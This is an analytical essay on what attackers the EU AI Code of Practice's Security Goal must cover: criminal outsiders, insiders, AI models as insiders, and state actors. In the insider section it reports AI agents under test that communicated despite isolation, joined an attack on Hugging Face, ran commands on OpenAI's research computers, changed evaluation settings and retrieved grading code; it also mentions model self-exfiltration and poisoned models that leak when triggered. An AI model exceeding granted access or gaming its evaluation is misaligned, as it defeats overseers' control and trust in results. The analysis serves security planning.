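The NCSC added that the attackers were not exploiting new kinds of weakness and that the tools gave the typical attacker no new capability. Three weeks earlier, its chief executive, Richard Horne, had similarly blamed the growing risk on old vulnerabilities that attackers can now find and exploit on a much larger scale (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). At that time, officials had seen a surge in newly discovered flaws but no matching rise in their exploitation.

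The Code measures outside attackers in people, months and euros, all of which AI saves. A gang can therefore become the equivalent of ten professionals without a new method of attack, by using AI to do more of the familiar work with the people it has.

That work can go quickly. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* that in October, AI agents run by Cathedral, a security start-up, entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. Crónica Viva's *Agentes de IA de la startup Cathedral acceden a los sistemas internos* (2026) adds that the agents got in through flaws in other companies' administrative and sales software. They reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and messages on Slack, the workplace chat service.

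The agents did not reach any model weights. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed limited information from its IT, sales and human resources systems, but said that its source code and users' conversations with Claude were safe. According to Anthropic, its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company blocked the access the same day. It had no evidence that anyone else had used the flaws, and it accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications.

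Cathedral's intrusion is therefore evidence about the first stage of an attack, not about how well Anthropic protects its models. The information could still have helped a real thief. Salaries and private messages, for instance, might reveal which employees are unhappy or short of money, and RAND considers bribery one of the most feasible methods for OC3. The incident also shows why a provider shouldn't take "several months" as a description of how attacks unfold. Attackers who get through the outer defences on the first day have the rest of those months to look for a way to the weights.

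On 1 December, the NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the warning came after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, a simulated network with no deliberately planted flaws. The NCSC called this "a significant step up in cyber capability".

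This doesn't contradict the agency's November statement from a week earlier, which was about the attacks the agency had seen. The test measured what the strongest models can do, and a criminal gang may not have access to such models yet. But a Security Goal has to remain adequate over time. If the gang gets access next year, the same ten people with EUR 1 million will be considerably more dangerous, and on the more convincing reading of the definition, they will still be among the attackers the goal must cover at a minimum.

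Measure 1.3 of the Code requires a provider to reassess its risk framework before the next annual review if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework is no longer adequate. One example that Samwald and colleagues give is that security mitigations have become, or are likely to become, materially less effective. A sharp improvement in the tools that attackers can buy would seem to qualify, even if nobody has attacked the provider yet.

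## Insiders, infiltrators and the model itself

Insider threats, the second class of attacker in Measure 6.1, already have access when an operation begins. In the Glossary, Samwald and colleagues define them as hostile operations by people, AI models or AI systems "with access to sensitive organisational resources". The definition also covers accidental leaks of a model. Their examples are senior managers, a senior member of the research team, other disgruntled employees, industrial spies who have infiltrated the company, and a model that copies itself out of secure storage, which they call self-exfiltration.

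Much of the security that companies build against outsiders is designed to keep them out, so it does little to stop someone who already works inside the company.

| Insider | Access at the start | Why defences against outsiders don't stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Senior manager | Authority over staff, and often the power to grant exceptions to security rules | The people who run the defences take orders from this person |
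| Senior researcher | Regular use of the parameters, and knowledge of where the copies are | A theft can look like ordinary work |
| Disgruntled employee | Whatever the job requires, such as control over other people's accounts | A login check only confirms that the right person is logging in |
| Infiltrator | A real job, perhaps chosen for its access | The company itself issues the badge and the password |
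| The provider's own model | The computers it runs on, and any tools and code that staff let it use | It already runs behind the outer defences |
| Another AI system, such as a coding assistant | The files and messages of the people it helps | Reading and passing on those files is its normal function |
| Someone who leaks a model by accident | Any of the above | There is no attack to detect |

RAND's second security level, SL2, consists mostly of industry best practice applied thoroughly. Its threat model leaves out insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level, so a company can meet SL2 without defending against them. Measures against insiders also help against hackers who pose as employees or take over their devices.

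### What counts as access

The Glossary doesn't say that an insider's access must be legitimate. If it is read literally, a hacker who steals a password becomes an insider halfway through the attack, because the hacker then has access to sensitive resources. That would make the limits on outsiders pointless. The definition of outsiders requires that they have no "pre-existing access", which suggests that an insider is better understood as someone who has access when the operation starts.

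British usage of "insider" is wider. According to *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on the risk of AI insiders, the UK's National Protective Security Authority changed its definition in 2023 to anyone who has, or once had, authorised access to or knowledge of an organisation's resources. It reserves "insider threats" for the small minority who pose a heightened risk.

Under the Code, knowledge alone doesn't make someone an insider. A former researcher whose logins no longer work may remember exactly how the company stores its model's parameters, but would be an outside attacker if they tried to steal them. A Security Goal can account for such people by assuming that outsiders may know what a former employee knows.

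An insider doesn't have to be an employee. A technician at a cloud company who has physical access to the servers that hold the parameters fits the definition. Appendix 4.4, which lists the Code's objectives for protection against insiders, covers contractors as well as employees. It includes people who might reasonably obtain access to unreleased parameters or to the systems that control such access.

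The appendix also shows which insiders its drafters had in mind. One objective covers people "attempting to gain work-related access", which includes infiltrators who are still applying for a job. Others cover models that try to copy themselves and sabotage of training, whether or not a human is responsible. No objective specifically addresses accidents. An accident isn't a "threat actor" in ordinary language, but the Glossary includes accidental leaks under insider threats, so the goal has to cover them.

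### The OpenAI engineer arrested in October 2026

On 9 October 2026, US authorities arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer. Prosecutors accuse him of hiding a recording device in a conference room, where the company found it behind a television on 30 September (ABC News, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, 2026). According to the complaint, cameras elsewhere in the offices had shown him near the room about six times that month, although he had no authority to enter it. OpenAI then put a camera in the room, which filmed him checking behind the television.

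OpenAI dismissed him. It said it had no indications that he had inappropriately accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report, adds that he had worked on OpenAI's product team since July 2025. On 6 November he pleaded not guilty to the only charge, intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison.

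Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which relies on CNBC, reports that prosecutors say Alfozan's computer held dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings and conversations, many of which discuss what may be trade secrets. In a motion, the defence says prosecutors admitted that they had found no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting for Saudi Arabia, where he is a citizen. Prosecutors replied that the defence wrongly assumes their investigation is complete. On 24 November a judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond, and jury selection is due to begin on 20 January.

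If the accusation is true, the operation needed very little skill or money. The device was a circuit board and microphone the size of a thumb, wrapped in toilet paper. A job at the company was enough to get it into the building, and network security would not have kept it out. The case is much weaker evidence about model theft, since nothing made public suggests that the parameters were at risk.

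Nearly two months after the arrest, and with the FBI investigating, the public evidence also doesn't show whether anyone else was behind the recordings. A provider has to set its security goal in advance, so it can hardly make that goal depend on whom an insider works for.

### No limit on skill, money or employer

The Code's definition of outsiders limits their strength and excludes states, but its definition of insider threats has neither restriction. An employee who uses a EUR 5 million exploit is still an insider, and a spy whom a government has planted in the company is also an insider, on the wording.

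A narrower reading is also defensible, in which the Code means insiders only at the strength RAND gives them within OC3, well below that of a crime syndicate. Several of the Code's examples, including the senior member of the research team, come almost word for word from RAND's definition. Together, the Code's outsiders and insiders look like OC3 split in two, which suggests the drafters may have wanted that class to be the minimum. It would also be odd for the Code to exclude states so carefully from one definition but include their agents in the other.

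I expect a company to make this argument, and it is partly persuasive as a guess about what the drafters were thinking. But the text counts against it. Samwald and colleagues copied RAND's figures for outsiders into the Glossary but left out RAND's restriction on insiders. They also added AI models, AI systems, accidental leaks and senior management, none of which appears in RAND's description of OC3. Senior management includes chief executives, who may well have more resources than a ten-person criminal group.

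The Code's treatment of infiltrators is further evidence that the drafters did not mean to stop at OC3. The Code lists infiltrators among its examples of insiders and sets a separate objective for them in Appendix 4.4. RAND's method calls for measures against planted employees only from SL4, the level above the one meant for OC3.

The definition isn't limited to "industrial espionage", which suggests a commercial rival more than an intelligence service, because the phrase is part of an example introduced by "e.g." Commercial and state espionage are also not always easy to separate. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* describes the original indictment of Linwei Ding, a Google employee whom prosecutors accused of stealing AI trade secrets while secretly working for two technology companies in China. Google's security problem would have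 been much the same if he had been secretly working for a government ministry instead.

Governments can also recruit existing employees. In an older case, unrelated to the one at OpenAI, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged In Plot* alleged that two employees had obtained private information about users for Saudi officials. A jury returned a verdict on one of them in August 2022, and the court later listed a re-sentencing, according to the department's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*. Many employees at a social network may need to see user data. Access to model parameters is easier to restrict to a few people, but those people are then obvious targets for recruitment.

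The wider reading is therefore better, though it covers only the person inside the company. Colleagues of the spy who tap the company's communications or attack its network from abroad are not insiders, because they start with no access of their own. Whether the goal must cover them depends on how the Code treats state-sponsored attackers in general.

The Code sets no upper limit on insider threats, so they include a conspiracy of the chief executive, the head of security and everyone who administers the servers. No company can stop that, yet Measure 6.2 requires mitigations that meet the Security Goal. A provider will therefore have to decide which insider threats to cover and justify that limit. The principle of proportionality gives it some room to do so, but how much is uncertain because the Code names insider threats as part of the minimum.

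### When the model is the insider

A model can be an insider because companies let models work inside their systems, with access to code, data and other computers. The Glossary uses the phrase "AI model" here, which includes every kind of model, although "model" elsewhere in the chapter means a general-purpose model with systemic risk. A small coding assistant bought from another company can therefore be an insider threat.

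The clearest example so far is from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks with little supervision. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and that about 700 had joined the attack.

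On 19 July, five agents used other agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's research computers, according to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026). They changed the evaluation's settings and retrieved private grading code. The agents were outsiders to Hugging Face but insiders to OpenAI, because they started from access that OpenAI had given them.

The Glossary doesn't define "hostile", so it is debatable whether they carried out a "hostile operation". METR thought their main motive was to learn how the evaluation was scored. If hostility requires an intention to harm the company, the incident may fall outside the definition. But the Glossary gives self-exfiltration as an example without requiring a particular motive, and the consequences of a stolen model don't depend on why it was taken. It makes more sense to treat an operation as hostile if it deliberately exceeds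 the access the company has allowed.

The Glossary's definition of exfiltration covers "access or transfer", so a model that gains access to its own weights in secure storage meets the definition even if it never sends them anywhere. The definition also covers "associated assets", though it is doubtful whether grading code is one.

A model can become a threat without any goal of its own. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe two ways this could expose a company's research secrets. An attacker might tamper with training data so that the finished model leaks information when triggered, or an internal assistant with broad access might show an employee information they aren't allowed to see. A Security Goal should cover both cases, as well as models that act against instructions.

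*AI Insider Risk* (2025) warns that AI insiders could be faster, cheaper and more effective than human ones, and that few organisations are thinking seriously about them. The risk is greater because a provider may run thousands of copies of one model, all with the same faults, whereas a human insider usually acts alone or with a few others. The July incident involved hundreds of agents, so a goal that covers only "a single compromised model instance" would be much too narrow.

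The model capabilities that Signatories must take into account also affect the threat from the model itself, because a stronger model is a stronger attacker. The provider should already have relevant evidence, because the Code lists the capability to evade human oversight and a tendency to collude with other AI models among the sources of systemic risk. Test results on these can help the provider judge what its newest model might be able to do as an insider. The provider needs the results early because Commitment 6 applies before release.

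### Writing the insider part of a goal

A goal that says only "insider threats" repeats the Measure. If two administrators stole a model together, nobody could tell from such a goal whether the security had failed or the provider had never meant to stop them. A more useful version might read:

> We intend our security to stop any one person with access to our systems, or any two acting together, from copying model parameters. This covers people in every role, including executives, security administrators, contractors and suppliers' staff. They may act willingly, for money or under threat, on behalf of anyone, and with tools supplied by others. We also intend to stop the same conduct by our own models and any other AI system we use, in any number of copies, and to prevent accidental leaks by anyone with access.

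This goal is demanding, and a provider may have reasons to choose a weaker one. More importantly, the goal determines which attackers are covered.

Roles are best described by what people can do, because job titles are misleading. Someone who can change access rights or delete logs may be more dangerous than a famous researcher who can only send the model questions. A provider could list who can read the parameters, who can let others read them, who can alter the monitoring, and who can physically reach the hardware. Executives need a separate mention even if they have no technical access, because they may be able to order someone else to provide it.

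The number of people acting together affects the cost of protection more than anything else in the goal. RAND's benchmark for SL3, its level for stopping insiders, includes multiparty authorisation, which requires more than one person to approve sensitive actions. A two-person rule stops a thief acting alone, but two thieves working together can approve each other's requests.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that each person with access has an independent 1% chance of turning hostile in a given period.

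| People with access | Chance that at least one is hostile | Chance that at least two are hostile |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39% | 9% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.4% |

Reducing the group from 50 to 10 people greatly lowers the danger in both columns, which fits RAND's view that limiting the number of people with access is critical. The last column may overstate the danger, because two hostile employees still have to find each other, or understate it, because a spy service that knows about the two-person rule will try to recruit two people. The independence assumption fails when two copies of the same AI model have to approve a request. Whatever misled one will probably mislead the other, so they shouldn't count as two approvers.

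Coerced employees deserve explicit mention because they are hard to spot. Someone whose family is under threat may have a spotless record and no grudge against the company, so background checks and monitoring for disgruntled staff are unlikely to help. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list seduction as a method alongside bribery and extortion. Although such a person is not hostile in the everyday sense, the provider still loses its model to a hostile operation.

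Both of the Code's definitions also apply when an outsider bribes or coerces an employee. A gang that pays a bribe is an outsider, subject to the EUR 1 million limit, but the employee who takes it is an insider, to whom no limit applies. A provider therefore can't exclude a EUR 3 million bribe from its security goal on the grounds that the gang spent more than the limit.

The goal should also state which attackers the provider excludes and why. Some companies exclude certain insiders in their own policies. The AI Office can at least examine a limit such as "no more than two people acting together". Excluding "sophisticated insiders" is much harder to defend, because the Code has no such exception and it is unclear whether "sophisticated" means a skilled engineer, an ordinary employee with a foreign government's tools, or the provider's own latest model.

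## Deciding whether state-sponsored attackers must be covered

Government hackers who attack an AI company from abroad are neither insiders nor "non-state external threats", and Measure 6.1 does not name state attackers. A Security Goal therefore has to cover them only if they count as "other expected threat actors", the measure's third class of attacker, which the Code leaves undefined.

This class is probably best read as including a state whenever the provider has good reason to expect an attack from one. The Code does not require every provider to defend against governments, but a provider can't exclude them by default. For the most capable models, the evidence from 2025 and 2026 makes it hard to justify a security goal that covers no states.

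### The case for covering states

A Signatory can't skip the third class, because "including" introduces a required minimum. Governments are threat actors in the ordinary sense of the term. Samwald and colleagues put "non-state" in the name of the first class but not the third, though adding it there would have kept states out of the goal altogether.

A company could reply that the third class, "other expected threat actors", would still have members without states, since it includes criminal gangs and commercial rivals that spend more than EUR 1 million. It could also argue that these other attackers must resemble a ten-person criminal team, because under the Glossary the items on a list indicate what further items might look like. But "other expected threat actors" is itself on the list, so the Glossary's rule applies only to attackers outside all three classes. The listed classes also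 don't share a level of strength, because the definition of insiders sets no upper limit.

Recital (i), which calls for purposive interpretation, also favours covering states, because the chapter exists to reduce systemic risk and many kinds of attacker could do harm with a stolen model. The wider meaning of "expected threat actors" is already the ordinary one. The company therefore gains little from the usual objection, which is right as a general rule, that a law's purpose can help a reader choose between two possible meanings but can't create a duty that the text lacks.

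The precautionary principle in recital (g) gives weaker support for covering state-sponsored attackers. It matters most where missing or poor data prevents a complete assessment of a systemic risk, and data on secret services will always be poor. But the recital's only concrete instruction is to take account of trends in research and adoption when identifying risks, which is a better reason to plan for future models than for state attacks that nobody has observed.

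Commitment 6 provides the most convincing argument for covering state-sponsored attackers. It requires signatories to keep the systemic risks from theft acceptable, and it does not limit who the thief may be. Suppose a provider thinks there is a 10% chance each year that a state will seriously try to steal its model, and a 50% chance that the attempt would succeed. The chance of theft is then 5% a year, or nearly 10% over two years. If the model could help someone shut down power grids, the provider can't make that risk acceptable by leaving the most likely thief out of its security goal.

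Commitment 6 requires protection "as specified in the Measures", so it can't demand more than Measure 6.1 does. However, under Commitment 4 a provider may proceed with a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable, and Samwald and colleagues list the "number, capacity, and motivation of malicious actors" among the sources of such risks. The risk of theft by a state is therefore part of that assessment whether or not the security goal covers states.

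The other reply is that a state may do less harm with a stolen model than a terrorist group would. A government that already has nuclear weapons gains little from a model's advice on building them and has to fear retaliation. This argument is fair for some weapons but much weaker for cyberattacks, which states carry out regularly. A state that steals a model may also fail to keep its copy secure.

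### The case against

The Code defines one outside attacker in detail, including its budget, and explicitly describes that attacker as non-state. Companies that sign a code need to know what they are agreeing to, so it would be odd for the drafters to define a threat from ten hackers this carefully and then use three undefined words to impose the far more expensive duty of defending against intelligence services.

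This is a serious argument, but the omission has other possible explanations. A single definition of a state attacker would have been hard to write, because the budgets of RAND's two classes of state operation differ by a factor of 100. The drafters may also have disagreed, or been unable to go further. In their statement, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, they mention "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" without giving details. If the wording is a compromise, it is weak evidence for either side.

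A second argument is that the Signatory defines its own goal. CSET (2025) points out that providers also decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. Together, these powers seem to let a Signatory accept the risk of theft by a state.

The company's freedom is limited. CSET also notes that the company must set its criteria in advance, which makes it harder to relax them when a profitable model is ready. It must also justify how those criteria keep the risk acceptable. A Signatory chooses how to describe its attackers, but facts outside its control determine whether it should expect them.

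Recital (c) requires mitigation to be proportionate "to the risks", not to the provider's budget. Recital (h) deals with company size separately and offers small and medium-sized providers simpler ways to comply. Companies are still most likely to argue that protection against states is disproportionate, because it is expensive and slows down research.

The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026) similarly describes the AI Act's requirements for these models as proportionate to the technology's capabilities. Proportionality therefore helps a provider whose model is only modestly dangerous but counts against one whose model could cause a catastrophe.

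The last argument is about feasibility. Measure 6.2 obliges a Signatory to meet its goal, and in 2024 RAND thought that nobody could yet stop the top operations of the most capable states. If the Code required every provider's goal to cover those operations, every provider would be in breach. An honest company that listed such attackers would also look worse than one that didn't mention them.

The difficulty of stopping OC5 attacks is a good reason not to read Measure 6.1 as automatically requiring it. But it is a weak argument for excluding states altogether, because most state operations are weaker than OC5 and RAND considered protection against them much more attainable. A risk also doesn't become acceptable because a provider can't prevent it. In that case, Commitment 4 requires the provider to withhold or restrict the model, or reduce the risk in some other way.

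### What lawyers, drafters and the Commission have said

Public commentary has mostly not addressed whether state-sponsored attackers must be covered. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported that providers must specify their threat actors. CSET explained the chapter's risk process at length but did not discuss which attackers it covers.

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a paper by legal scholars, describes the Code as expecting providers to define security goals "in light of foreseeable threats" and to protect against those threats proportionately. "Foreseeable" is broader than "expected", since people can foresee threats they don't think will happen. The paper does not argue for this wording, so it only modestly supports including state-sponsored attackers.

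The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) says that the final Code takes a higher-level approach to providers' risk frameworks than the previous draft and drops some highly prescriptive provisions. Leaving the third class undefined fits that approach, because the provider then has to work out whether state-sponsored attackers must be covered, and the regulator has to check the provider's answer.

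The drafters wanted the AI Office to publish ongoing guidance on how to comply as circumstances change. Such guidance could settle whether state-sponsored attackers must be covered, because the Safety and Security Chapter has to be interpreted in accordance with it. The Office's taskforce of Signatories discussed the chapter on 17 July 2026. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* lists the meeting's subjects as model safety, systemic risk management and copyright compliance.

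The AI Office may first answer this question in private technical dialogues with companies, which it expects to intensify after August 2026, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. Providers have to publish summaries of their Model Reports only in limited circumstances, so outsiders may never learn what the Office accepted.

### What makes an attacker "expected"

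The expectation could be the provider's, the regulator's or a well-informed outsider's. If only the provider's own beliefs counted, a company that never looked for evidence of state attacks would have lighter duties than one that did. If the regulator's secret intelligence counted, a provider could breach the Code without being able to know it.

It makes more sense to ask what a competent provider would expect from the evidence it has or could reasonably get. Samwald and colleagues treat forecasts this way in the rest of the chapter. They ask each provider to estimate when it will reach the next tier of risk, refer to what a provider can "reasonably foresee", and require it to state its assumptions and uncertainties.

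It is harder to say how likely an attack must be to count as "expected". The word could mean more likely than not, or it could mean likely enough to prepare for, as when people lock their doors because they expect burglars, without thinking that a burglary this year is probable. The second sense suits the Code better because the AI Act defines risk by both the probability and the severity of harm. The worse the consequences of a theft, the less likely it needs to be before a provider should plan for it.

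RAND's estimate of more than 100 OC4 operations a year for each top cyber power helps show what is realistic. If one of these powers aimed a single operation a year at a frontier AI developer, chosen at random from ten, each company would face a 10% chance of attack every year. With three such powers acting independently, the chance would rise to about 27%.

These are illustrations, and the assumption that a state picks companies at random is certainly wrong, because it would prefer the one with the best model. Still, they show that if a state directs only about 1% of its routine operations at AI developers, each developer faces a serious possibility of attack.

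A provider can replace such guesses with evidence by using methods it needs for its risk assessment anyway. Measure 3.1 lists several, including open-source intelligence, incident databases and expert interviews. If the provider's risk scenarios include a government misusing the model, it also needs a good explanation for why the same government wouldn't try to steal the model.

A company's published forecasts matter too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic as expecting to eventually need a security standard that protects against theft by "state-level adversaries". A company that has published such a forecast can dispute when this protection becomes necessary, but it can hardly claim that state-level attackers are unforeseeable.

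### The evidence of state interest in AI developers

There is little public evidence that states have tried to steal model weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights by anyone as of December 2025. It still describes the weights of leading models as attractive to attackers "ranging from amateur hackers to nation-states", and says AI data centres may be unable to withstand the strongest of them.

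The lack of confirmed thefts is only weak evidence that states aren't interested. A spy agency that copied a model would try to hide the theft, and the company might not notice it or might keep quiet. Failed attempts might not become public either. If providers waited for a confirmed theft before protecting against states, the first victim would be unprepared.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions another breach, an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems. Microsoft blamed a Russian state-sponsored group for a break-in to its corporate email that it disclosed in January 2024. Since Microsoft is a Signatory, this is evidence that a state will attack a company that signed the Code, though Microsoft has many secrets besides AI models.

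Government warnings are more common, but some apply to AI developers more closely than others. In August 2026 the NSA (2026), the US signals intelligence agency, joined a warning about QTFY, a China-linked hacking group that targets the military and critical infrastructure. The warning shows that the group is active and capable, but on its own it gives an AI company little reason to think it will be targeted next.

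Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the White House made a much more specific accusation in April 2026, that China was running campaigns to copy American models' abilities through their answers. OpenAI and Anthropic had already accused Chinese companies of this. Axios places the accusation in a long history of American accusations that China steals intellectual property through cyber espionage. The case of the Google engineer accused of secretly working for Chinese companies is also part of that history.

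Nearly all of this evidence comes from American agencies, companies and politicians, who have their own reasons to emphasise a threat from China. Their accusations are not court findings. Other states are also worth considering, since a provider in Europe may interest several governments.

The third kind of evidence is the value of the model. The European Commission warns that advanced AI cyber capabilities could soon be "weaponised against our critical infrastructure and our society". It adds that the strongest capabilities are concentrated in a few models, which makes each of them a more attractive target for a state that lacks one.

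This value can fall quickly. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report with the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. It cites an American developer's finding that the newest model from Zhipu, a Chinese company also known as Z.AI, could build complete cyber exploits on its own at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview, an American model, had been considered too dangerous for general release.

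Anyone can download Zhipu's model and remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. A state therefore has much less reason to steal a model that is no better at hacking, so a provider should compare its model with what a state can already get for free, and repeat the comparison every few months. A model that is no better at hacking is not necessarily exempt from Commitment 6, because it may be better in other areas, such as biology.

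### Distillation is not theft of weights

Much of the recent evidence concerns distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. A distiller sends the stronger model huge numbers of questions through ordinary accounts and collects the replies. The distiller never obtains the weights but gets a new model that imitates some of the original's abilities, whereas a thief who copies the weights gets all of them at once.

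The most detailed accusations are in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory that the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued in September. It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (small pieces of text) since at least late 2024 from American models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

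The agencies say the companies got around the restrictions by sending requests through cloud providers, resellers and a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations", which hide a customer's location. Teams of developers shared premium subscriptions bought in bulk. When a provider blocked one route, software automatically switched to another. The companies also tried to extract the models' step-by-step reasoning, and checked the quality of the answers to see whether a provider had tampered with them.

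Some of the advisory's details look unreliable. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic released that model only at the end of September 2025. The general accusation doesn't depend on this date, and others had reported similar activity earlier. According to Just Security, Microsoft's researchers saw people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek taking large volumes of data through OpenAI's interface as early as 2024, and Google has documented attempts to extract Gemini's abilities.

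For a Security Goal, the important question is whether any of this was the work of a state. The NSA, CISA and FBI conclude only that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". A government can know about an operation without ordering it or paying for it. The House Homeland Security Committee adds that leading Chinese developers receive support through state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. This ties them more closely to the state, but general support is not the same as payment for a particular operation.

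The campaigns are therefore strong evidence that well-funded companies badly want the capabilities of American models, but weaker evidence that the Chinese government is trying to steal weights. They could even be evidence against that, because a company that can learn most of what it needs from a model's answers has less reason to risk stealing the weights.

That may change as defences improve. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, has argued that distilled models may not keep their abilities as detection improves, Axios reports. If he is right, stealing the weights will become more attractive to the same companies and to any government that supports them.

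Distillation also requires different defences. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to look for suspicious accounts and patterns of use, subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, and share information with one another. These measures would not stop an intruder who had reached the servers where the weights are stored, and even perfectly isolating the weights would not prevent distillation through a public service.

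A provider should therefore distinguish the two when describing its attackers. The agencies call some of the distillers' methods "unauthorized access", a phrase also used in Commitment 6, but a US advisory doesn't determine what the EU Code means. The Code's definition of exfiltration is clearer because it concerns assets in secure storage, where a model's answers to customers are not kept.

### States that steal for money

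Governments steal money as well as secrets. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, as The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft...* (2026). According to Binance's own investigation, which Futurism covered in November 2026, the theft followed months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

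The theft does not show that North Korea wants AI models. Cryptocurrency is already money, but a thief who steals a model still has to sell it or run it. An AI developer is therefore probably a less attractive target for a state that mainly wants money, at least until someone shows that stolen weights are easy to sell.

The case is more relevant as evidence of attackers' methods and resources. If the FBI and Binance are right, a state spent months preparing an attack on one private company. Sham interviews would work just as well on an AI developer's engineers, whom recruiters presumably contact often. The $6.3 billion is 630 times RAND's $10 million limit for an OC4 operation, so a small part of it could pay for many such operations.

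It also shows why a goal should define state attackers by their resources, not their motives. A provider that plans for "espionage by nation states" and, separately, for "financially motivated criminals" with EUR 1 million might leave out a government team that steals for profit but has a state's resources.

### No states, routine operations or top-priority ones

After weighing this evidence, a provider may expect no outside attackers from states, only routine operations by capable states (RAND's OC4), or both these and operations to which the most capable states give top priority (OC5). The conclusion depends mainly on the model and on what the provider will build next.

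| Answer | Facts that support it | Facts that count against it |
|---|---|---|
| No states | A downloadable model is about as capable in every dangerous field; the model has reached no high tier of risk; no sign that states have targeted the provider or similar companies | A much stronger model is in training; the provider's systems give access to another company's weights |
| Routine state operations (OC4) | The model is at or near the frontier; it would give real help with cyberattacks or weapons; governments warn that states are targeting AI developers; the provider has predicted such attacks itself | States can already get the same capabilities for free |
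| Top-priority state operations (OC5) | The model has military or cyber capabilities that no rival state has; the provider considers it too dangerous to release; governments treat it as a strategic asset | Other developers will probably catch up within months; several other companies have equally good models |

A provider near the bottom of the Code's scope can reasonably conclude that it doesn't need to cover state-sponsored attackers. The training threshold of 10^25 operations includes models well behind the best, and an intelligence service has little reason to spend a year and $10 million attacking one of them. The provider still needs to record its reasons. Because Measure 6.1 also counts expected capabilities, the provider can no longer safely rely on this conclusion once it starts training a model that a state would want.

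A security goal that covers OC4 is the most defensible choice for a frontier provider today. Its weights are a valuable target, several governments have the means to attack the provider, and companies in at least one rival country have spent two years trying to copy what its models can do. No single piece of evidence proves that states are after the weights, but a provider that excludes OC4 would have to explain why states that break into so many other organisations would not target it.

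Some companies may want to cover states that use broad, untargeted methods but not those that target the company specifically. That is better than leaving states out, and it may be reasonable for a model just behind the frontier. The evidence supports it poorly for a leading developer, because a state that wants a particular model will target the company that has it.

OC5 is the hardest case to decide. States reserve OC5 operations for a handful of targets, so most providers have no reason to expect one. But a model might well be such a target if it could disable another country's infrastructure and no other country had a model to match it.

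An OC5 operation can take years, while a model's lead may last only months. If Zhipu's model did catch up with Mythos Preview in five months, a years-long operation aimed only at Mythos Preview would have finished too late to be worthwhile. A patient state would instead try to get lasting access to the company and take each new model as it appears. A provider should therefore judge the threat by its whole line of future models. A company that expects to stay in the lead for years has more reason to plan for OC5 than one that is briefly ahead.

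If such a provider expects OC5 attackers but can't yet stop them, it can't honestly leave them out of the goal or promise to stop them. It would have to show in some other way that the remaining risk is acceptable, for instance by keeping the most dangerous capabilities out of the model or by delaying training until it can protect the weights.

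## Comparing the required protection with RAND's levels

The Code requires roughly the level of protection that RAND calls SL3, but its list of controls is shorter and less strict than the one RAND's experts thought a company needs to reach that level. Every Signatory must protect its models against a ten-person criminal team and against insiders, the same attackers RAND designed SL3 to stop. But Appendix 4 of the Code leaves out several of RAND's SL3 controls, and Measure 6.2 lets a Signatory replace the listed controls or introduce them in stages. An earlier draft required SL3 by name, while the final text mentions RAND only once, as an example.

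### The attackers are those of SL3, or stronger

Every valid Security Goal covers the outside attacker described in the Code. The drafters took that description from RAND's account of the crime syndicates that SL3 should stop. Measure 6.2 obliges a Signatory to meet its goal, so SL2 protection isn't enough.

In some respects the Code requires more than SL3. Its definition of insider threats includes a provider's own models, whereas RAND's SL3 benchmark has no measure to stop a model from copying its own parameters.

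The standard of success also differs, so a provider can reach SL3 and still fall short of Commitment 6. A system reaches SL3 if it will "likely" stop the attackers, but it satisfies Commitment 6 only if the remaining risk is acceptable. Suppose a system stops 80% of serious attempts by criminal gangs, and the provider faces one attempt a year. Most people would call that "likely", yet the provider has a 20% chance of having its model stolen every year. That risk may be tolerable for a model only slightly better than those anyone can download, but hardly for one that could help somebody release a pathogen.

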